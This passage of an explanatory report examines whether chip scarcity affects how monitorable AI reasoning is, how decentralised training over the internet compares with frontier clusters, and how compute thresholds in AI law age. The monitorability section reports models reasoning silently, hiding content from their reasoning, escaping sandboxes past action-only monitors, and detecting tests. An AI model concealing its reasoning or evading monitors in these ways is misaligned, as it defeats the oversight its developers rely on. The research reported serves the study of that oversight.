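| Training a model to reason briefly | Inference compute | Less to read, and possibly less informative |
| Training on other models' outputs | Training compute | The text remains, but the model may control it better |
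| Better data and methods for the base model | Training compute | Less need to write |
| Looped layers | Memory for parameters | Some steps move inside the model |
| Fully latent reasoning | Written tokens | Little or nothing to read |

The first three rows are inferences from how the methods work, not results of direct tests. Lower precision, for instance, might change a model's behaviour in ways that also affect its reasoning. But DeepSeek relied most on these methods, and its models still write out their reasoning at length.

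A company short of inference compute would probably be most tempted to train its models to reason briefly, because this needs no new architecture. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took a model whose reasoning had become less monitorable after compression and gave it extra training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This improved its monitorability, and also helped two models that had lost monitorability for other reasons. Some of the damage is therefore reversible, although repairing it also takes compute.

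If a shortage led developers to adopt latent reasoning, they would probably keep using it after the shortage ended. Alex Mallen, one of the researchers who responded to the news about Astra, warned that companies would find it very costly to go back to models that think in natural language.

### What researchers found in late 2026

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some had weakened faster than AISI expected.

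One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. AISI expressed the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about six. When OpenAI released Astra, AISI gave a figure of about 30 minutes and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. Even if the true figure were half as high, it would still be well above six minutes.

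AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions and don't show how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Reading a model's actions can't fully replace reading its reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and it still refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

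OpenAI looked for the causes. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what it writes. They found that the first improves as the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

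> perplexity = e^(average prediction error per token)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity tended to be better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) uses evidence from other sources and reaches a similar conclusion about perplexity.

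The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that larger models had more control over their reasoning, that control fell as reasoning got longer, and that reinforcement learning reduced it. But in Astra, control rose during reinforcement learning. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about what to write 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still investigating what had changed between these models.

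Developers can also damage written reasoning by accidentally letting the process that grades a model during training take that reasoning into account. If the model were penalized for shortcuts described in its reasoning, it might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of avoiding them. Anyone reading the reasoning would then think the model had improved more than it had. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such leaks into grading among several known threats, and Anthropic has reported making a similar mistake.

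Such errors can happen no matter how many chips a developer has. But scarcity could make them harder to correct, because a developer with little compute would be more reluctant to repeat a spoiled training run.

### Does scarcity cause opacity, or does plenty?

Scarcity is probably not the main reason models become opaque, because the clearest loss of monitorability appeared first at OpenAI, one of the companies with the most compute, rather than among the developers with the fewest chips. 新浪网's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to pretrain Astra. DeepSeek, with far fewer chips, published detailed designs that keep written reasoning. ByteDance did build the looped models in the experiment, but those are small research models.

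This comparison is limited because Astra is also more capable than the Chinese models, and AISI has not published equally detailed tests of them. The Chinese models may not yet be capable enough to reason without writing out their steps. But in that case the difference would still come from capability, which grew largely because compute did.

The perplexity result is a more direct reason to think that abundant compute helps make models opaque. More training compute, better methods and better data all lower perplexity. Suppose training compute now grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. In a slowdown, training compute might grow twofold and methods improve 2.5-fold, so that effective compute grows fivefold. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to a model's ability to reason without writing, that ability would improve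 about 40% more slowly in the slowdown.

A hardware slowdown would give overseers more time, but it might not make a dangerous model any easier to inspect. If opacity depends only on capability, a model that reaches some dangerous level in 2032 will be as opaque as one that would have reached it in 2029. A slowdown would make such a model easier to read only if developers reached that level with a weaker base model that writes out more reasoning. OpenAI's March findings support this possibility, since smaller models and models that reasoned for longer had less control over what they wrote.

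Scarcity could also make models harder to inspect. Developers short of chips train more on other models' outputs, which can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and they have reason to shorten reasoning to save inference compute. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are large. Fully latent reasoning would matter more than either, but the evidence that scarcity would lead to it is weak. Developers would adopt it for better performance whether or not chips were scarce, and Astra's reported use of looping suggests that a company with plenty of chips may try it first.

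Present evidence better supports growing capability than scarcity as the cause of models becoming harder to inspect, though scarcity may also contribute. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki lists better pretraining, models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning, and the mixing of reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. The list doesn't include a need to save compute.

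### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment to separate the two causes would have to vary compute independently of the pressure to economise. A developer could train four base models with the same recipe, using 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and then apply three versions of the same reinforcement learning to copies of each. In the first version, the model could write any number of tokens without penalty. In the second, it would lose reward for each token it wrote. In the third, it would use looped layers under the same total compute budget as the second.

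Researchers would measure how hard a problem each version could solve without writing out its reasoning, and how often a monitor could tell from the written reasoning what had led to the answer. They would compare versions at the same accuracy as well as at the same size, since otherwise a more capable model might look opaque only because the problems were easy for it.

If larger models were harder to monitor even without a penalty for reasoning tokens, compute would be a cause of lower monitorability. If the penalty made models of every size harder to monitor, scarcity would also be a cause. The penalty might instead matter only in the largest models, because small ones can't solve the problems without writing out their reasoning. In that case, a slowdown that began now would be riskier than one that had begun in 2023, because developers would start limiting tokens when their models could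 already reason silently.

The largest of these models would take about as much training compute as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so only a well-funded developer could run the full experiment. Researchers could run a cheaper test on the open-weight models that Chinese companies release after the American restrictions of November 2026, since anyone can run those models and read their full reasoning. They could compare them with earlier models of similar ability, made when chips were easier to get, and check whether the newer models write less reasoning or reveal less in it.

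## Demonstrations of decentralised training: could scattered machines replace large clusters?

Scattered machines can now train models of useful size, but they can't yet replace a frontier cluster. The largest model that independent contributors have publicly trained over the internet took about a thousandth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4. The methods would probably work at a larger scale, but these projects don't have enough chips, and most kinds of hardware slowdown would leave them with fewer.

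### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to spread training over many machines is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a copy of the model. Each machine processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter. The machines average their gradients, make the same change to every copy, and start the next batch. In a large data centre this cycle repeats several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

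A gradient has one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by exchanging gradients at that speed would take about 5,000 years. Data-centre links are thousands of times faster. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts them at tens of gigabytes a second between machines and hundreds within a single machine.

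Keeping the copies identical also makes every machine wait for the slowest. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A data centre can swap in a spare machine and restart from a saved copy. Volunteers' computers may drop out every few minutes, so a training run handled the same way would spend most of its time restarting.

### Fewer and smaller updates

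Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made the exchanges much rarer. The name stands for distributed low-communication training, and each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up what it learned in those steps.
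4. The sites average their differences and apply the result to the starting copy, along with part of the change from earlier rounds.
5. Every site takes the new shared model and begins again.

With eight sites, this method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A site can be a single machine or a whole data centre, but *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) recommends fast links between the chips within each site.

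Later methods make each exchange smaller. Sites can send each number with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and carry the rest over to the next round. They can also send the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids bursts of traffic.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's version, which also removes the waiting. A central program merges updates from whichever sites send them within a short grace period, so a broken site doesn't hold up the others. Google found that 4-bit updates worked about as well as 16-bit ones, but 2-bit updates made the model unacceptably worse.

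All these methods require each site to have enough memory to train a full copy of the model. Agora avoids this by giving each contributor's machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine compresses its results about 100-fold and passes them to the next. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) instead gives each machine only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and reports training a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

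### How much data a site sends

The largest public run so far provides realistic numbers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Each site did 30 local steps in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. At 32 bits per parameter, a full update is

> 72 billion × 4 bytes = 288 GB

The run sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That makes an update smaller by a factor of

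> (4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

or about 2 GB. Ignoring pauses for communication, each site would send these amounts:

| Scheme | Updates per day | Size of each | Data sent per day | Average upload speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, an update every step | 2,160 | 288 GB | 622 TB | 58 gigabits a second |
| An update every 30 steps | 72 | 288 GB | 21 TB | 1.9 gigabits a second |
| An update every 30 steps, compressed | 72 | 2 GB | 142 GB | 13 megabits a second |

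The total saving is about 4,400-fold, and a home connection could handle the upload in the last row. Downloading is harder because every site fetches the updates of all the others, which is 37 GB a round with 20 sites. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds a round with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second, but downloading 37 GB in 70 seconds requires more than 4 gigabits a second. Perhaps the limit applied to each of a site's eight GPUs separately. If so, contributors needed much faster connections than most homes have.

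### The public runs

Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis Research build networks for training AI models over the internet. The compute figures below for Consilience and Covenant-72B are calculated from model size and the amount of training data.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines at one time | Training compute, FLOP | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10²² | 82% of time spent computing |
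| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | No figure | 2.9 × 10²³ | No figure |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 on average, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis | 3.1 × 10²² | 63% of a central cluster's output per unit of compute |

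The efficiency figures measure different things. A machine that never waited for the network would score as fully efficient on the measures used for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, even if its chips ran slowly. The Pluralis figure compares the whole system with a cluster of H100s, so it is a stricter test.

Prime Intellect and Nous chose who could take part. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join, checked whether samples of the submitted updates improved the model, and rewarded useful contributors through a blockchain. Pluralis accepted mostly consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout.

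Lidin and colleagues tested several of these models alongside centrally trained ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage.

| Model | Trained | Approximate compute, FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Centrally | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% |
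| Consilience | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2, 65 billion parameters | Centrally | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centrally | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B is about as good as centrally trained models of similar size and compute, while Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. The models also differ in data and training recipe, so the table can't show how much scattered training reduced quality. Covenant-72B also only matches older models, such as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

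Google's comparisons are better controlled, because it trained the same models with both scattered and conventional methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the scattered method and 64.4% for the conventional one. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. Pluralis also compared its scattered run with a centralised one, and the scattered run had slightly higher error. But both runs used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how much quality was lost to compression.

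Reinforcement learning is easier to decentralise because much of the work is attempting problems, which a machine can do with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way to refine an existing 32-billion-parameter model into INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. However, Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

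### How far this is from the frontier

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Even a small central cluster can do more computation than the training runs over the internet. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are used for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected the main training to take about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned total as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times Covenant-72B's, on 11 Nvidia racks holding 792 GPUs.

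Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, from a tiny base, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends had continued, internet training would have caught up around the middle of 2031. But Covenant-72B's compute is within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs, so the record for internet training has hardly risen in 2026.

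Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop further growth soon, and that the harder problem is collecting enough chips. It makes three comparisons:

- The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. Some of the rest are idle at any time, but no project could borrow more than a fraction.
- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 40 times Covenant-72B.
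- The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI would buy roughly a one-gigawatt site, capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The Bitcoin comparison seems generous, since it assumes that contributors could earn as much from AI training as miners do from Bitcoin. Interest has been much smaller so far. Pluralis received requests to join from only 612 internet addresses in 40 days, though its limit of about 60 machines may have discouraged others. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could keep growing fast for three to six years but is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

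Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight costs as much performance as cutting training compute 1.5-fold. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, the penalty for 10,000 sites is

> 1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

so they would need six times as much compute as a central cluster. This is a long extrapolation, and Google found almost no loss with eight sites in its newer system. Nobody has tested thousands.

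Better methods could make internet training matter well before it reaches frontier scale. Scher estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability falls 20-fold a year. At that rate, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP less than two years later. If the compute needed only halved each year, it would take nearly eight years. The test scores suggest that internet projects have been slow to use these gains, since Covenant-72B came almost three years after LLaMA-2-70B and still needed more than half as much compute to match it.

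### Joined data centres and pooled small machines

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet without central control. The companies could reach the frontier much sooner, but their approach weakens oversight far less.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out a design for a company that needs ten gigawatts for AI training. The design places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The data centres could together complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute used for Grok 4, in roughly 100 days.

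A large company can buy enough bandwidth for the sites to exchange full updates at every step, so this design doesn't need DiLoCo. Each batch takes about five seconds to process and less than a quarter of a second to synchronise, so the run takes at most 5% longer. The network costs about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. To measure a training run split this way, an inspector would have to add up the compute of several sites instead of checking one. But the smallest site in Epoch AI's plan uses 300 megawatts, and all of the sites belong to one known company.

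Pooled small machines are harder to oversee, because they have many owners and can sit in ordinary buildings. But the public runs still had organisers a government could approach. Pluralis ran the program that admitted machines, and it also hosted the model's first and last parts. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company.

A hidden group could use its own machines and avoid public organisers, but it would still need a lot of chips. At Covenant-72B's training speed, a machine with eight B200s does about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would take about 2,900 machines, or 23,000 GPUs. With the efficiency loss extrapolated above, the resulting model would be only as good as one trained centrally with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Buying that many chips would be difficult to hide, even if they were spread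 across small buildings.

Smaller runs are more worrying. About 290 machines could do 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, and on the same extrapolation the result would match a centralised run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Scattered training is therefore more plausible as a way to copy an existing dangerous capability in secret than as a way to reach a new one first.

### Would a slowdown push developers this way?

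Large companies already have reasons to use several sites, mostly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI notes that American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and that utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer. Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get one, because it is simpler to run and suits any training method. Slower growth in compute would usually ease the pressure to use several sites, but chip stagnation might not, because developers would then need more chips and more electricity for each increase in compute.

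A supply shortage leaves fewer chips for decentralised training to pool. Owners can rent out almost any chip they have, so fewer sit idle, and a project that trains over the internet has to outbid companies that would use the same chips more efficiently. Volunteers with consumer graphics cards might stay, but they provide little compute.

A hardware shortage gives large companies a reason to use their own spare capacity. In one of Google's experiments, four groups of chips trained a small model, and 12 more joined whenever they were free. For the same total compute, this cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training with the same extra chips. One company still controls all the chips, even if they are far apart.

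An imposed limit could give developers the strongest motive to scatter their training, depending on its wording. If the limit applied only to large sites, developers could divide a training run among smaller ones and accept some loss of efficiency. They would gain much less from doing this if the rule limited the number of chips each developer may own.

Chip stagnation would make old hardware more useful. At the recent rate of improvement, a five-year-old chip offers about a seventh of the performance of a new one for the same purchase price. If chips stopped improving, an old chip would perform as well as a new one until it broke. Better chips normally displace older ones quickly. During Pluralis's run, the RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, fell from 32% of contributors' machines to 9% in about a month, while its successor rose from 17% to 31%.

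Google has also shown that different generations of chips can train a model together. The slowest group of chips was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added more speed differences to make the test harder. The model performed about as well as one trained with all groups waiting for each other, and the chips were never idle. Douillard expects mixing chips this way to extend the useful life of older hardware.

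If hardware stagnated, old chips would stay useful for longer, but large companies would benefit from this too and would have less reason to sell theirs. Stagnation would help small, scattered projects only as second-hand chips accumulated outside the big data centres, which would probably take years.

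## Law and monitoring: would slower hardware make AI easier to govern?

A hardware slowdown would make the frontier easier to govern, because fewer new developers would reach it and inspectors would have fewer chips to track. But laws based on training compute would still go out of date as methods improve.

### Why regulators count chips

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to track than datasets or training methods, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Few companies make the chips or their memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with the cooperation of these companies could find out where nearly all new AI chips go.

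Training compute is also useful to lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A law can therefore impose duties on the developer before anyone can test the model. But compute is only a proxy for what lawmakers care about, which is how dangerous the model is.

### The thresholds in force

| Law | Training compute above | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
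| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Any developer that offers such a model in the EU | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Any developer that trains such a model, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; larger companies also publish a safety framework |
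| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may use. In the EU, a model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category, and can change the threshold without a new law.

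California's threshold counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the definitions are due to be updated annually. A state department recommends changes each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

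Training compute is a poor guide to which of two recent models is more capable, so a legal threshold based on it can cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 used five times California's threshold, while GPT-5, which scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, used about a third less than the threshold. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and OpenAI has duties in California anyway if any of its other models crossed the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly above Grok 4, with too little compute to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's main training run for V4-Pro would have crossed the EU's threshold with another 3% of training.

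### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP of training today, and better methods divide that amount by g each year. It falls below a threshold T after

> log(C ÷ T) ÷ log g

years. For a capability that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what Grok 4 used, the results are:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after three years, FLOP | Falls below 10²⁶ after | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
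|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 years |

Barnett uses the threefold rate in warning that governments may become unable to monitor all the compute that matters. Scher estimated a 20-fold rate for catching up, and at that rate the capability would fall below California's threshold in about six months.

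Growth in compute has the opposite effect, since it carries more models over the threshold each year. An invented industry shows how the two combine. It has twenty developers, each with half as much training compute as the next larger one, and the largest trains on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three of them are above 10²⁶ today, and only the largest can reach the best current capability. Three years later, the numbers are:

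| Illustrative case, yearly rates | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers able to reach today's best capability | Able to reach it while below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ×5, methods ×3 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Compute ×2, methods ×3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Compute flat, methods ×3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Compute flat, methods ×10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

If methods improve threefold a year, the law misses two capable developers however fast compute grows, because the gap between the law's compute threshold and the compute a capability needs depends only on methods. But a hardware slowdown raises the proportion of capable developers the law misses from two in twelve to two in five.

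So a threshold would miss more developers in a slowdown only if the slowdown also made methods improve faster. Methods would probably improve more slowly in a stall. But copying an existing capability can go much faster, so the last row is plausible for the first few years.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, partly addressed this. It also covered models that a developer distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. That rule would be easier to apply to a large company's smaller models than to a rival's, because a rival that collects a frontier model's answers without permission is unlikely to report it.

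### Two kinds of exclusion

Keeping developers away from the frontier is different from keeping them away from a particular dangerous capability. In the invented industry, if compute stalls completely, the same three developers stay above the threshold, but the number that can do what only the leader could do before rises from one to five. This result would reassure someone worried about the newest capabilities, such as an AI that might escape its developer's control, but not someone worried that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, because that danger doesn't shrink when the frontier moves on or stands still.

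Even so, the five are far fewer than the twelve without a slowdown. Efficient methods do let more organisations reach a given capability, but so does growing compute, and the number rises fastest when the two are combined. The number of actors counts against a slowdown only if progress in methods speeds up enough to replace the missing compute, or if organisations are measured against the frontier rather than a fixed capability.

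A regulator could keep covering the same capability by lowering the compute threshold as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. After about five, it would match the compute used to train Covenant-72B, which contributors trained over the internet, and the regulator would be dealing with universities and small start-ups. The revenue tests in California and New York would exempt most of them from the heavier duties. In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

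A threshold also covers only those who train models. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, anyone can run it without training anything.

A slowdown would probably help regulators most by giving them more time. California reviews its definitions once a year. If a slowdown cut the growth of effective compute from 15-fold to fivefold a year, as in the earlier example, models would change much less between reviews. Rules, tests and trained inspectors would stay useful for longer.

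In one of the four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe rival countries holding each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This arrangement is stable only while each country can see what the others are building. They think visibility is probably high now because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A hardware slowdown would preserve that visibility if the frontier still needed those chips, but would gradually remove it if efficient methods took over.

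### What long inference adds

California's threshold counts the compute used to refine a model after its original training run, but no training threshold counts the compute used to run the finished model.

Ord cites a rough estimate that 1,000 times more inference has about the same effect as 100 times more training, which implies that ten times more inference is equivalent to about 4.6 times more training. A developer could train a model on 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of California's threshold, and run it for ten times as long as usual. On problems that suit long reasoning, it would do about as well as a model trained on 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

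Safety tests have the same problem. A tester who gives a model an hour of computation learns little about what it could do with the month of computation a customer may buy. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release have also become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested.

Scarce chips would limit this loophole. Running a model at 1,000 times the usual length on more than a few problems takes many chips, and most people who do so rent them from a cloud company. Regulators could ask cloud companies to report very large inference jobs, as they ask developers to report large training runs.

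### Checking an imposed limit

A reporting law can rely largely on trust, because most companies obey disclosure rules and former employees can expose those that don't. An imposed limit needs stronger checks, because anyone who evades it gains an advantage over those who comply.

Barnett distinguishes two kinds of limit. One caps the operations a developer may perform in a given period, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. Governments could enforce it by allocating time on central cloud computers, or with counters built into the chips. The other caps the hardware a developer may own, for example the equivalent of five H100s. This is easier to check, because an inspector only has to count chips, not find out what they did, but it is also looser. Five H100s running at a third of their top speed do about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a month, over four times the monthly cap in the first example, and their owner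 can run them for years.

Both would rely on several sources of information:

- A register records the owner and location of every advanced chip from the day it leaves the factory. To confirm a location, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away.
- Sales records from makers of chips, memory and packaging show how many chips should exist. If a factory bought memory for 100,000 chips and registered 90,000, inspectors would ask about the rest.
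- Electricity records and satellite images can reveal a data centre that nobody declared.
- Inspectors visit declared sites to count the chips and check how the machines connect to each other.

Electricity use is a much better clue to large training runs than to small ones. An H100 running at a third of its top speed does about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35,000 of them. Each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, for a total of 49 megawatts, which a utility would notice. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then three years later the same capability would take about 1,300 chips and less than two megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary commercial buildings.

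Chip stagnation would make AI easier to govern because newer chips would not further reduce the electricity it needs. A chip shortage would make smuggling more tempting because buyers would pay more, but manufacturers and customers would also track each chip more closely.

### How much must inspectors account for?

Suppose inspectors want to be sure that nobody can secretly complete a forbidden run. In the worst case, one group holds every chip they have lost track of. The unaccounted share of the world's chips therefore has to stay below

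> chips needed for the run ÷ chips in the world

The figures below are based on Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and the run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. In cases where the stock grows, the assumed rate is 2.5-fold a year.

| Illustrative case | World stock, in H100s | Chips needed for the capability | Inspectors can lose track of at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 15.7 million | 35,000 | 1 chip in 450 |
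| Three years later, stock grows, methods stay the same | 245 million | 35,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Three years later, stock stays the same, methods improve ×3 a year | 15.7 million | 1,300 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Three years later, both | 245 million | 1,300 | 1 in 190,000 |

If the stock of chips stops growing, the inspectors' task after three years is about 16 times easier than it would otherwise be, but better methods still make it 27 times harder. Even the 2025 standard looks hard to meet, given how many chips smugglers have got past the export controls.

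The worst case is too pessimistic about missing chips, which would probably belong to many owners who could not easily pool them. Training across scattered sites would also waste some of the chips' computing power. But the worst case leaves out the risk that owners misuse chips that inspectors have counted. A declared data centre, for example, might fit a forbidden training run in between its customers' jobs. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how to monitor known compute and how much of it a halt would need to cover.

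A limit on chips is easier to enforce if a government imposes it while the stock is small, because the government then has fewer chips to find and does not have to trace years of old sales. A hardware slowdown before the limit would keep the stock smaller and so make the limit more practical.

### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 the two leading American developers discussed limits based on perplexity rather than compute. Perplexity is a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It measures progress in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. They would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and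 monitor their models well enough.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* extended this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Altman and Brockman wrote that its abilities relative to people should be limited, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the technology journalist Constantin (2026) points out that they didn't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules.

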